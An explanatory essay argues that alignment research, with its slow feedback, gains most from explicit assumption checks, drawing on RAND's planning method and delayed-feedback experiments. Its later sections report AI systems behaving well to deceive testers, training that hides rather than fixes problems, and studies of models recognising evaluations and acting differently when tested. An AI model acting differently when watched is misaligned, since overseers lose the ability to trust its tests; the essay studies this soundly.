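# Why long feedback loops may make alignment research need explicit assumption checks most

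## The claim and the planning methods it concerns

An assumption check is a structured procedure for listing the premises a plan depends on and asking which could be false. Armies, intelligence agencies and companies have used such procedures for decades. Some people who work on AI alignment have argued that their field needs them too, for reasons that would make it need them more than most fields do. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, and much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

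A company moving its customer records to a new database might assume, without looking closely, that every old record follows the documented format. If that is false, the first test transfer fails, an engineer traces the fault to a batch of odd records, and the team has a better plan within a few weeks. A research group building tools to detect deception in AI models from their internal computations assumes that the tools will still work on models far more capable than any it can study. The group could publish good, correct results for five years and still know little about whether that assumption holds.

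The database move is an operational plan, which has a fixed goal and results that people can see while they carry it out. The research group is pursuing an alignment agenda, a research programme that follows one approach to alignment over several years. The two differ in their feedback loop, the cycle of acting, observing the result, tracing it to a cause and revising the plan. The company completes this cycle in weeks. The research group acts and observes all the time, but it may get no result that bears on its most important premise until someone builds the more capable model. In both cases the premise is a load-bearing assumption, meaning that its failure would force a significant change in the plan.

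### Assumption-Based Planning

The phrase "load-bearing assumption" comes from a planning method that RAND, an American non-profit research institute, developed for the US Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) presented the method as a replacement for the Army's practice of extrapolating current trends into a most likely future, in an exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead, and planning for that future. In very uncertain times no single future is very likely, so the RAND group proposed starting from what the existing plan takes for granted, which planners can know today. They defined an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. The method needs a finished or nearly finished plan to work on and does not produce plans itself.

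Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which has the same title as the report, goes through the five steps using the example of someone planning a quiet Friday dinner for two on the patio of a good restaurant.

1. Identify the assumptions. The plan takes for granted that both people are free on Friday, that the restaurant has a patio table, that the evening will be warm and dry, that the car will get them there and that the planner can pay.
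2. Find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. A vulnerable assumption is one that plausible events could make false within the period the plan covers. The guest's being free is load-bearing in every version of the dinner. On a first date it is also vulnerable, while on a spouse's birthday it is fairly safe. Good weather is vulnerable whoever the guest is.
3. Define signposts. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail. If Friday morning's forecast is for rain in the evening, it is time to postpone the dinner or move it indoors.
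4. Define shaping actions, which planners take now to make an assumption hold (or to bring about its failure, where they would welcome that). Nobody can do much about the weather, but the planner can phone ahead for the table and take an unreliable car to the garage.
5. Define hedging actions, which planners take now to prepare for an assumption's failure. The planner pictures the car dead in the drive on Friday evening and asks a neighbour today about borrowing hers. Picturing it dead halfway to the restaurant suggests joining a breakdown service.

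Dewar uses the example of a bad car to distinguish shaping from hedging. Repairing the car is shaping, because it protects the assumption. Asking the neighbour is hedging, and it makes sense only to someone who has briefly treated the failure as certain. Dewar thinks most planners find that harder, and the 1993 report recommends inventing and exploring a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed.

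Planners have to take the first two steps in order, but can then do the other three in any order or at the same time. They also have to set a time horizon before judging vulnerability, since an assumption that is safe for two years may be unsafe over twenty. Dewar and colleagues count an event as a threat to an assumption only if it would be a change from today, is plausible within the horizon and bears on the organisation's plans. Planners do not have to predict that the event will happen.

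Most of the difficulty is in the first step, identifying the assumptions. Any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of them, nearly all trivial, and the dangerous ones tend to be among those nobody wrote down. In the dinner plan, one might be that the guest likes seafood. A single question would settle it, but a planner who hasn't noticed the assumption has no reason to ask. Part of Dewar's remedy is to hand the list to someone outside the planning group and say that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which tempts a fresh reader to add the obvious one that is missing.

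Assumptions can also enter a plan late. Dewar describes a manufacturer that responds to a competitor's cheaper product by rebuilding its own factory in a novel way. The rebuild adds assumptions that were not part of the original threat, such as equipment arriving on time and interest rates staying stable for three years, and in its enthusiasm the company may never list them. Other assumptions are stated at first and later taken for granted. RAND's summary of *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) attributes many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Dewar therefore recommends reviewing a plan's assumptions even while the plan is succeeding.

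### Three related methods

The key assumptions check is a method used in intelligence analysis. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* says analysts contend with "incomplete and ambiguous information" and the limits of the human mind. To do the check, they write down their current judgement, list every stated or unstated premise that must be true for it to hold, and challenge each one. According to an online summary, *Key Assumptions Check*, the exercise is most useful at the start of a project, but it also suits a group that has worked on an issue long enough to form a strong mind-set.

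In a premortem, a technique developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, team members suppose that their project has already failed and give reasons why. McDermott (2023), who attended one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate, remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful and recalls that the exercise got everyone talking.

Discovery-driven planning is a method for new business ventures that MacMillan (1995) and Rita McGrath set out in *Discovery-Driven Planning*. Managers state what they do not know, then arrange the venture to find out while it is still cheap to stop. A later account, *Discovery Driven Planning*, gives the aim as learning as much as possible while spending as little as possible. The method depends on feedback more openly than the others do, since a venture's hypotheses "can be tested only by experience", as Leavy (2009) put it in *Tools for planning new strategic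 growth initiatives*.

### The argument about alignment

The case for thinking that alignment research needs such checks most can be laid out in four steps.

1. Feedback normally exposes false premises. People who act on one get a bad result, trace it to its cause and change the plan, whether or not they had ever put the premise into words.
2. Alignment agendas get little of this feedback, for three reasons. Some failures may appear only in future AI systems. Chances to test are few. And motivated reasoning, which is judging evidence in the way that favours the conclusion one wants, can go uncorrected for years.
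3. An explicit assumption check can do part of the work that feedback does elsewhere.
4. So alignment agendas gain more from assumption checks than operational plans do.

The second premise uses two more terms. A proxy test is an experiment on a present system that stands in for a future system that nobody can test yet. Most experimental alignment work that aims at future systems consists of proxy tests, and people disagree about how much can be learned from them. The first critical try is the first use of a system so capable that nobody could undo a failure of its alignment. If there is such a moment, the most informative test of an agenda is also one where a failure would be irreversible.

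The alignment researcher Paul Christiano states the first premise in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano wrote that people usually solve technical problems by iterating and fixing failures, and that they often settle hard disagreements about method very slowly, by seeing what works. So feedback can be slow even where it is available.

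*Disagreements about Alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the fullest version of the argument from long feedback loops to stated assumptions. It begins with ordinary science, where rival frameworks predict different outcomes for the same experiment, somebody runs it, and over time one framework loses. Late in the nineteenth century, physicists observed black-body radiation and the photoelectric effect, which classical mechanics predicted wrongly. Quantum mechanics eventually replaced it at small scales, without anyone having to organise a review of the foundations. Engineers have it easier still, because they can leave underlying assumptions alone if what they build works.

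Rival alignment agendas may differ only on predictions that nobody can check. The post gives two examples. One is that interpretability (working out what a model is doing from its internal workings) will stop being possible once a system passes human capabilities. The other is that every artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which the author means a system at least as capable as humans across a range of domains, will have an interest in resisting shutdown. Researchers have no AGI to experiment on and may get only one attempt at aligning one, so in the worst case they could get no experimental evidence on either prediction.

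The severity of the problem depends on how far results from weaker systems carry over to AGI, and the post describes a spectrum of views on this. At the optimistic end, aligning weaker systems shows how to align AGI, so alignment works like any other science and the field needs no special work on its foundations. At the pessimistic end, success on weaker systems gives no information about aligning AGI. Researchers fall somewhere in between, so one may believe an experiment has solved the problem while another thinks it has little bearing on it. The author thinks this disagreement may be the biggest barrier to agreeing on the field's foundations.

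More research alone does not remove the barrier. A group can build better interpretability tools for years without asking whether the scheme those tools serve would produce an aligned AGI. The post borrows the terms "rowing" for work within an agenda and "steering" for work on whether its foundations are sound. For steering, it proposes that researchers state the assumptions of their frameworks more clearly, that outsiders "red-team" an agenda by making the strongest case that it will fail, and that the field hold conferences on foundations. The author is unsure about the post as a whole and doubts some of these proposals in particular.

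Adam Shimi (2022), of the AI safety company Conjecture, had made a similar call in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*. He took the phrase "epistemological vigilance" from a group of French sociologists around Pierre Bourdieu, who used it for the habit of making explicit, and questioning, the assumptions behind one's theories and experiments. He gives the example of a researcher who asks children to sort their play activities into three categories chosen in advance, then takes the sorting as proof that the categories are real, though no result could have counted against that premise. Shimi lists six assumptions that cause little trouble in ordinary science and engineering, including that researchers can experiment on the thing they study and can safely try again. He worries about researchers who never consider these assumptions, but he does not ask anyone to agree that all six fail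 for alignment.

In a comment on Shimi's Alignment Forum post, Gordon Seidoh Worley added that unexamined assumptions lead researchers to accept methods that won't align a system (false positives) and to reject sound ones (false negatives). Worley considered false positives more worrying. These sources are not wholly independent, since *Disagreements about Alignment* draws heavily on Shimi's earlier essays.

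All of them focus mostly on the second premise. The third premise and the comparison in the fourth are the least examined parts of the argument.

The third premise requires checks to have some sensitivity, which is the probability that a check identifies a premise as false when it is false. *Disagreements about Alignment* offers one encouraging case. Ambitious value learning, the project of having an AI system learn what humans value so that it can act on it, assumes that such learning is possible under reasonable conditions. In "Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever", Stuart Armstrong gave theoretical reasons to think this assumption might be wrong, without needing a future system to test it on. He could examine that assumption by argument, but whether an interpretability tool will work on a model that nobody has trained is at least partly a question of fact, and a check may produce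 only a clearly stated doubt. People can also raise the right doubt without persuading anyone. Dewar opens his book with a group of US officers who meet in 1940 to think about how a war might start. One suggests a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismiss it out of hand.

The comparison in the fourth step is hard to settle. In its favour, Dewar says that Assumption-Based Planning adds most when the future is most uncertain, because planners then have to assume more and are more likely to overlook something. But Dewar and colleagues also say that the method is more useful on mature plans than on tentative ones, which are less likely to reveal the assumptions behind critical trade-offs. An alignment agenda may well be both uncertain and tentative. Shimi also grants that none of his six difficulties is by itself unique to alignment, and his argument depends on all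 six occurring together.

Checking assumptions also has downsides. *Disagreements about Alignment* points out that work on foundations takes time away from building alignment methods, and that harsh criticism could end a promising agenda, especially if many people defer to one person's poor judgement. The benefit to weigh against these downsides depends on how likely the plan's premises are to be false, how likely the check is to detect a false premise, and how much better it is to find out now than later. A long delay before feedback makes finding out early more valuable. But it may also make checks less likely to detect false premises, because people who go years without learning which of their doubts were justified have little chance to get better at doubting.

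## How feedback exposes a false assumption, and what delay costs

Experience can correct a false premise only after the plan produces an outcome that depends on the premise and someone observes that outcome, traces it to the premise, and revises the plan. Delay and noise can interfere with each of these steps.

### From outcome to revision

The test transfer in a database move depends on the format of the old records, so it fails if the company has the format wrong. The number of lines of code its engineers write each week doesn't depend on the format, and would look just as healthy if every record were malformed. An outcome can test a premise only if it would probably be different were the premise false. When feedback is slow, the outcomes that meet this standard are years away, and until then the team sees only outcomes that can't test the premise. The research group with its deception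 detectors is in this position.

Someone then has to notice the outcome. In a plan that runs for weeks, the people who made the assumption are still around when the result comes in. Over five years, staff leave, the team changes what it measures, and early records go missing. Noise also makes the outcome harder to detect. Suppose a false assumption lowers a factory's monthly output by 2%, while output varies for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 5%. The manager needs about 25 months of figures before the average shortfall is twice its standard error, a rough threshold for telling a real effect from chance. With only one such figure a year, the same test would take 25 years.

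Finding the cause of a bad result is harder still, because the result shows only that something is wrong. If a plan has twenty premises, any of them could be the cause, as could bad luck or poor execution. Engineers narrow down the possible causes by changing one thing and testing again, which works well when a test takes a day. If it takes two years, the team will have hired people and changed its methods before the result arrives, and each change is another possible cause.

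People can also credit a success to the wrong cause. *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman) describes fieldwork in a manufacturing company where managers who missed a production target could either put time into maintenance and better processes or press the workforce to work harder. Pressure raised output at once, because workers took the extra time from maintenance. The breakdowns came later, and managers did not connect them with the pressure. Over time they came to believe, falsely, that their workers were lazy and that process improvement was impossible in their company, and the early feedback strengthened that belief.

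Finally, the people in charge have to change the plan. By the time a slow result arrives, they have spent years on the approach and promised results to funders, and if the result is noisy, anyone who would rather carry on can reasonably ask for more data. Changing the plan late is also less useful, since a team that discovers its error in month 58 of a 60-month programme saves only two months of work.

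Correction needs all four steps, so the chance that one test corrects a false premise is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each step has an 84% chance, the test leads to a correction about half the time. If each has a 67% chance, it does so only 20% of the time. If the outcome doesn't depend on the premise, the chance of correction is zero, however careful and honest the observers are.

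### Experiments on delayed feedback

Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman turned the factory's problem into a computer simulation, with no human subjects. A simulated manager divides a fixed stock of resources among three activities for 240 periods and tries to find the split with the highest payoff. They deliberately made the task easy, with a single best split (a half, a third and a sixth) that never changes and payoffs that fall smoothly away from it. The manager uses one of four learning rules. The simplest ones repeat what has worked or try small random changes. The most sophisticated, a regression, estimates each activity's contribution from all the past data and is given the correct form of the payoff formula at the start.

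Without delays, all four rules finished with average payoffs between 94% and nearly 100% of the best possible. The group then delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to 16 periods, while the manager went on believing that it acted at once. As the delay grew, every rule for learning from experience eventually did worse than picking a split at random and never changing it, which earns 74.5% of the best payoff on average. Many runs also settled on a poor split and stopped exploring.

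The harm came from a false assumption about how long results take, not from the delay itself. In the later journal version, *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (2009), all four rules reliably found the best split when the manager judged the delay correctly. More sophisticated learning didn't remove the harm from misjudging it. In 3,000 runs of the earlier version with randomly chosen settings, each extra period of error about the delay reduced the regression rule's payoff by roughly 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 0.7 points for the rule that repeats what has worked. The regression rule still had the highest average payoff.

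Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge that a truly rational manager would test her belief about the delay as well as look for a better split, and that their simulation leaves out this kind of learning. In planning terms, the simulated manager has a false load-bearing assumption and never checks it. The simulation is therefore good evidence that such an assumption can hurt results when feedback is late, but it doesn't show whether a person would have questioned it.

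Experiments on people show more mixed effects of delay. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) had MIT students manage the inventory of a simulated business for 30 rounds while sales varied. They incurred costs for changing production and for letting stock drift from its target. Diehl varied how much their production decisions raised or lowered sales, and whether this effect came after zero, two or four rounds. Nine students completed all 13 combinations.

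Diehl scored each game as the lowest possible cost divided by the actual cost, so a perfect score was 1. The average was 0.70 when production had no effect on sales, and about 0.44 in the two worst conditions, both of which had the strongest effect. Delay hardly changed the scores. When production did affect sales, the averages were 0.55, 0.55 and 0.53 for delays of zero, two and four rounds. Nine students are too few to rule out a moderate effect of delay, and Diehl told them the conditions before each game. Simulated managers who knew the true delay also did well.

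But Rahmandad and colleagues cite a later paper, *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995), among the studies in which delays made people's decisions worse. Knowing what makes a task complex may not help much. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (Atkins, Wood and Rutgers, 2002), the reasons participants gave for their decisions showed that they knew what made the task complex, but they could not cope with that complexity effectively under either of the two feedback formats.

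Practice also has limits. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1993), people repeated the same market simulation. Their average scores rose, but the harm from complex feedback did not shrink with experience. They had learned to do somewhat better without understanding how the market worked. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a review of 33 studies, similarly found that task features mostly had significant effects on performance, while no single measure of cognitive or learning style explained the results.

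*Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) reports the experiments closest to the situation of a research group with a favoured approach. Members of the general public and experienced managers ran a simulated service firm in which several strategies could work. Longer delays pushed both groups towards strategies with quick returns, even where a slower one was better. Delay and uncertainty could also lead people to stick with the strategy they had first favoured. The managers were more confident in their initial beliefs, and they did worse than the general participants when those beliefs about the firm were wrong.

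*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* reported a related experiment in which noise harmed learning only when delays were short. Perhaps people facing long delays were already learning so little that noise could not do much more harm.

In all these games, people could have gone wrong simply because they lost track of which action caused which result. Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) removed most of that difficulty in *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*. In their two main studies, 226 people made repeated choices between colours or patterns worth different numbers of points. They saw part of the points for each choice straight away and an equally important part one turn later. They were paid at the end of the session, so early points were worth no more than late ones.

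Participants nevertheless gave the immediate points 2.4 times as much weight as the delayed points in one study and 1.4 times as much in the other. In the study with the larger bias, people picked the better option 88% of the time when it was the one that showed more of its points early, but only 53% of the time, barely above chance, when it showed more of them late and the worse option showed more early. The bias grew over the session.

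So even a one-turn delay, with a clear cause, can make people give late evidence too little weight. An alignment group also gets some feedback early, such as benchmark scores and the reception of its papers, and may rely on it too heavily for the same reason. This is only an analogy, because the participants were choosing colours against a time limit, while a research group can spend months arguing about what a result means.

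### Kind and wicked environments

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if it gives people accurate and timely feedback on their judgements, and wicked if the feedback is missing or misleading. One of his examples is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who had a reputation for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was probably infecting them. His predictions kept coming true, which gave him more reason to trust his method.

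*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) bases the distinction between kind and wicked on how well the setting where people learn something matches the setting where they apply it. By this definition, fast feedback is not enough to make an environment kind. A research group may get a benchmark score within an hour and still be misled if it will apply the lesson to a very different model. Slow feedback also does not always make an environment wicked. A farmer trying a new crop gets only one harvest a year, but that harvest is a direct result of growing that crop on that land.

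Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in judgement, and Gary Klein, who devised the premortem and studied expert skill, disagreed for years about how far to trust expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must offer cues that people can notice and that are reliably related to what happens next, and people must have long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those cues. Experienced fire commanders can meet both conditions, but stock pickers fail the first, however long they have been doing it. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

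These conditions apply to assumption checks as well as to plans, since picking out the weak premises in a list relies partly on intuition. An engineer who has worked on thirty database moves has seen which premises tend to fail. A researcher asked whether a deception detector will work on a much more capable model has had no such opportunity to learn, because she has never seen a premise of that kind turn out true or false. The environment may also be too irregular, because nobody knows how reliably the behaviour of present models predicts that of future ones.

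However, a check can also draw on theoretical argument and indirect experience. Readers can judge a theoretical argument, such as Stuart Armstrong's about ambitious value learning, step by step. Researchers have also watched many machine-learning methods fail on data unlike their training data, and this experience is relevant even though it is indirect. Long delays therefore give good reason to expect a check to be less sensitive, but they don't imply that its sensitivity falls to zero.

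### What a check saves

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how low a check's sensitivity can be before the check stops being worthwhile.

Expected net saving = p·s·w·L − c

In this formula, p is the chance that the premise is false, and s is the sensitivity of the check. If the premise is false, the team wastes w researcher-months of effort each month (a researcher-month is one person's work for a month) until feedback exposes the error, which is expected to take L months. The check takes c researcher-months whatever the result. With probability p·s, the premise is false and the check detects it, which saves w·L researcher-months.

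In this example, both kinds of plan have p = 0.3, w = 6 and c = 3, so each has six people working on a premise with a 30% chance of being false. Each monthly test of the operational plan has a 50% chance of exposing a false premise, so exposing one takes two tests on average, and L = 2.

The alignment agenda lasts 60 months, with a test every 24 months that has a 20% chance of exposing the error. The chance that the error is first exposed at month 24 is 20%, and at month 48 it is 16% (the 80% chance that the first test misses it times 20%). In the remaining 64% of cases, work continues until month 60. So L = 0.20 × 24 + 0.16 × 48 + 0.64 × 60, or about 51 months.

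| | Operational plan | Alignment agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Time between tests | 1 month | 24 months |
| Chance that a test exposes a false premise | 50% | 20% |
| Expected months until exposure (L) | 2 | about 51 |
| Effort wasted if the premise is false (w·L) | 12 researcher-months | about 305 researcher-months |
| Sensitivity at which the check breaks even | about 83% | about 3% |

Setting the net saving to zero gives the last row, s = c / (p·w·L). With these numbers, a check on the operational plan has to catch more than four in five false premises to save more time than it takes, while a check on the agenda needs to catch about one in thirty. A check with 90% sensitivity would save the operational plan only about a quarter of a researcher-month, but one with 10% sensitivity would save the agenda about six researcher-months.

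The gap remains even if tests of the agenda are worthless. L then rises to the full 60 months, and the break-even sensitivity falls slightly, to 2.8%. Because the tests are few and weak, most of the expected waste comes from the length of the programme.

The two teams also learn very different amounts from passing a test. Suppose a sound premise always passes. After four monthly passes, the chance that the operational plan's premise is false has dropped from 30% to under 3%. After the agenda's premise passes both of its tests, over four years, the chance that it is false is still 22%. The operational team therefore has a reason to stop worrying, but the agenda's team has nearly as much reason to check its premise as when it started.

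The results depend a good deal on the other inputs. Some work keeps its value after a premise fails. For example, interpretability tools might remain useful on present models even if they never work on more capable ones. If two-thirds of the effort is useful either way, w falls to 2 and the agenda's break-even sensitivity rises to about 10%. The formula also assumes that the team acts on what the check finds. If the team acts only half the time, the break-even values double, and no check could break even on the operational plan.

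The formula doesn't limit how far delay might reduce s, the check's sensitivity. The agenda's L is about 25 times the operational plan's, so the agenda's check saves more only if its sensitivity is more than about a twenty-fifth of that of the plan's check. If the plan's check catches 90% of false premises, an agenda check that catches 5% would still be worth more. But if years without feedback have left researchers catching only 2%, the agenda's check loses about one researcher-month on average, and if they catch none, it loses all three researcher-months spent on it. The sensitivity of real checks has to be established empirically, because the model doesn't predict it.

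The formula also counts only wasted effort as a harm. Suppose the operational plan's premise fails in use and causes damage equal to another 100 researcher-months of work, which an earlier warning would have prevented. The break-even sensitivity for that plan then drops from 83% to about 9%. If the first feedback could be a disaster, a check can be worthwhile even where L is short. Counting harm also strengthens the case for checking alignment agendas, and could strengthen it enormously if a failure would be irreversible. The comparison would then depend much more on the size of the harm than on the months saved.

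Checks can also reject sound premises. Let f be the chance that a check rejects a given sound premise. Suppose that dropping a sound premise wastes as much effort per month as keeping a false one, and for as many months. The expected net saving is then [p·s − (1 − p)·f]·w·L − c. With p = 0.3, the bracketed term is positive only if the check is more than 2.3 times as likely to reject a false premise as a sound one.

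Suppose a check catches 30% of false premises. If it also rejects 10% of sound ones, it saves the agenda about three researcher-months. If it rejects 15%, the agenda loses nearly eight, while the operational plan loses about three. A long L magnifies the benefit of good judgement in a check and the harm of bad judgement equally.

Slow feedback leaves this second kind of error uncorrected too. A company that wrongly decides its old records are unusable can discover the mistake within a month by running one test transfer. A research group that abandons a sound agenda stops producing the results that might have vindicated it, so the mistake may last much longer than L. The group can limit the damage by hedging when it doubts a premise, for example by moving one of its six researchers to an approach that does not depend on it. If the premise is true, this does less harm than abandoning the agenda,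 but if it is false, five people are still building on it.

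## Failures that appear only in future systems

Suppose the research group's deception detector catches 95 of every 100 lies that researchers plant in today's best model. That result supports the group's agenda only if findings on current models also hold for more capable ones. Almost every alignment agenda relies on this assumption, and its own experiments usually don't test it.

A formula with invented numbers shows how much can depend on it.

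P = g·q + (1 − g)·b

Here P is the chance that the detector works on the future model, q is the chance that it really works on present models, and g is the chance that results from present models carry over. If they don't carry over, the detector still has some chance b of working, whatever the experiments showed. With g at 50%, q at 70% and b at 20%, P is 45%. Several more years of excellent experiments might raise q to 99%, which would bring P to just under 60%, but more experiments of the same kind could not raise it above 60%. Evidence that raised g to 80% would bring P to 60% with q still at 70%.

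One good piece of evidence about g would therefore help the group about as much as years of its normal work. Two essays from 2022 explain why such evidence may be hard to get.

### How iterative design can fail

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that if trial and error works for alignment, humanity will probably survive very capable AI, because people will see the problems and fix them. Catastrophes would then occur mostly in worlds where trial and error fails, so researchers who want to reduce the risk should mostly prepare for those worlds.

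Wentworth mentions two ways the loop can fail that his readers already knew about. Capabilities might jump so suddenly that researchers have to get the first system past the jump right, or a system might behave well to deceive its testers. He spends most of the essay on more ordinary failures, which he considers more robust.

One kind of failure is the hidden problem. For example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, so they stop reporting errors and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more common, has the same effect. It removes the problems that raters notice and favours the ones they overlook, even in weak models. An outcome that could expose a false premise still occurs, but nobody observes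 it. Wentworth admits that real organisations hide problems all the time and that humanity has survived this, but he argues that twentieth-century organisations were not powerful enough to wipe out the species.

People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI system for a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works, and he shares it online without asking whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. Testing how well it generates power would not have led him to ask.

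A researcher could ask an AI system which questions to ask, but then he has to judge the answers. A medieval lord who has never seen gunpowder might hear from one adviser that it will explode and from another that it lets people see distant places. He doesn't know enough to tell who is right, and mixing the powder to find out is dangerous. Picking better advisers is hard for the same reason, just as people who can't program find it hard to tell good programmers from bad ones.

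This second failure affects assumption checks as much as experiments. Dewar's remedy of showing the list to an outsider works less well when the outsider and the planners lack the same background knowledge.

Some harms appear slowly. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test of an engine would have shown what the lead did to people. Showing that would have taken a test lasting decades on a large population, and the public use of leaded petrol in effect became that test.

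Wentworth calls optimising what is easy to measure a more fundamental failure. He quotes Christiano, who contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. Trial and error works well for persuasion, where the result is easy to see, but it is little use for the second task, because Bob looks equally convinced whether or not he is right. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime without preventing any crime.

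Only some of these failures require a more capable system. Raters overlook problems in present models, and researchers can study that now, for example by planting a known flaw and checking whether training removes or merely hides it. Wentworth's essay therefore covers more than failures that appear only in future systems. Its discussions of the sudden jump and the deceptive system bear most directly on g.

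### Six assumptions of ordinary science

The six assumptions that Shimi lists are more abstract than Wentworth's stories, but they say more exactly how the generalisation premise could be false.

| Assumption | What ordinary research takes for granted | Why it may fail for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | People can estimate the limits of the problem, such as the heaviest load on a bridge | Nobody knows a useful upper limit on what future AI systems could do |
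| Direct access | Researchers can experiment on the thing they study | The systems of most concern don't exist yet |
| Iteration | Researchers can fail safely and try again | A single failure of a very powerful system could be a catastrophe |
| Relaxed ergodicity | Averaging over what a system might do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later | A powerful system can make outcomes likely that are now too rare to count |
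| Closedness | Researchers can study the thing by itself or in a simplified setting | A capable system could exploit features of the world that the simplified setting leaves out |
| Newtonian response | An intervention has straightforward, predictable effects | A system that pursues a goal may find another route when people block the first |

Other fields manage without some of these advantages. Geologists have no direct access to the events they study. In computer security, an attacker can learn a secret from a chip's power consumption, which most formal models of the chip leave out. A cancer drug that blocks one signalling pathway may lead the tumour to rely on another. Shimi argues that in alignment the difficulties reinforce each other. Without a bound on what a system can do, nobody can say how bad a failed first attempt would be. If the first attempt might be disastrous, researchers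 can't wait until they have direct access.

At the time of the essay, Shimi's company, Conjecture, expected all six assumptions to fail by default. This forecast was based on argument. Someone who expects AI capabilities to level off, or expects developers to limit them (which Shimi lists as one legitimate response), could reasonably reject parts of it. Experiments on present models can now provide some evidence about the last assumption in the table, because a test is an intervention and models have begun to react to being tested.

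### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If the model then behaves differently, the test no longer shows how it behaves in ordinary use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

Models recognise tests well when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The answers were scored by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each beat their predecessors. But a model that can spot a test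 when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks.

Anthropic has looked for signs that its models act on their ability to recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema collects figures from the company's safety reports. An AI judge scored each transcript of an automated audit, drawing on readings of the model's internal state. It judged that in 43% of transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Anthropic wrote that the behavioural effects in another model, Claude Opus 4.8, appeared to be modest.

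Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of real programming work. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. People usually fear that models will behave better when tested, but all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

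A possible explanation is that the models misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they worked out that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that they tested only six models.

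Studies disagree on whether models behave differently when they mention being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which models that mentioned it often behaved more safely, and warns that counting such mentions may be an unreliable measure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which the mentions had little effect on behaviour. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Researchers could subtract a constant bias from test results, but an effect that varies in size and direction between models and tests is much harder to correct for.

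Evaluation awareness can also make a training method look better than it is. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work in which OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained models not to scheme (pursue goals covertly). The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising that they were being tested. That would be a hidden problem of the kind Wentworth described, though nobody has established how much of the improvement it explains.

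Infobae reports that OpenAI expects each generation of models to be better at detecting tests, and this trend matters more for the generalisation premise than any single figure. A test environment that one generation takes for real may look artificial to the next, so the same test can give less information about a more capable model than about a weaker one. Hsu and Arnesen found the gap by comparing the test with records of real use, which do not exist for a model that nobody has used yet.

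### Replies to the pessimists

One objection to Wentworth is that he poses a false dichotomy. Iteration can work for some failures and not for others in the same world, and even in the same model. It can also partly work if the feedback is slow or noisy but still informative. The two groups of problems are also connected, since a tool that researchers build to fix a visible fault may later help them find a hidden one. If iteration removes part of most risks, improving it could be worth more than preparing for worlds where it fails completely.

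Wentworth can accept much of this objection. He says only that catastrophes would generally occur where the loop fails, and his advice about where to work depends only on that tendency, not on a sharp boundary. But the objection does weaken the inference from "some failures will escape iteration" to "we learn little from the results of iteration", and the case for assumption checks should not rely on that inference.

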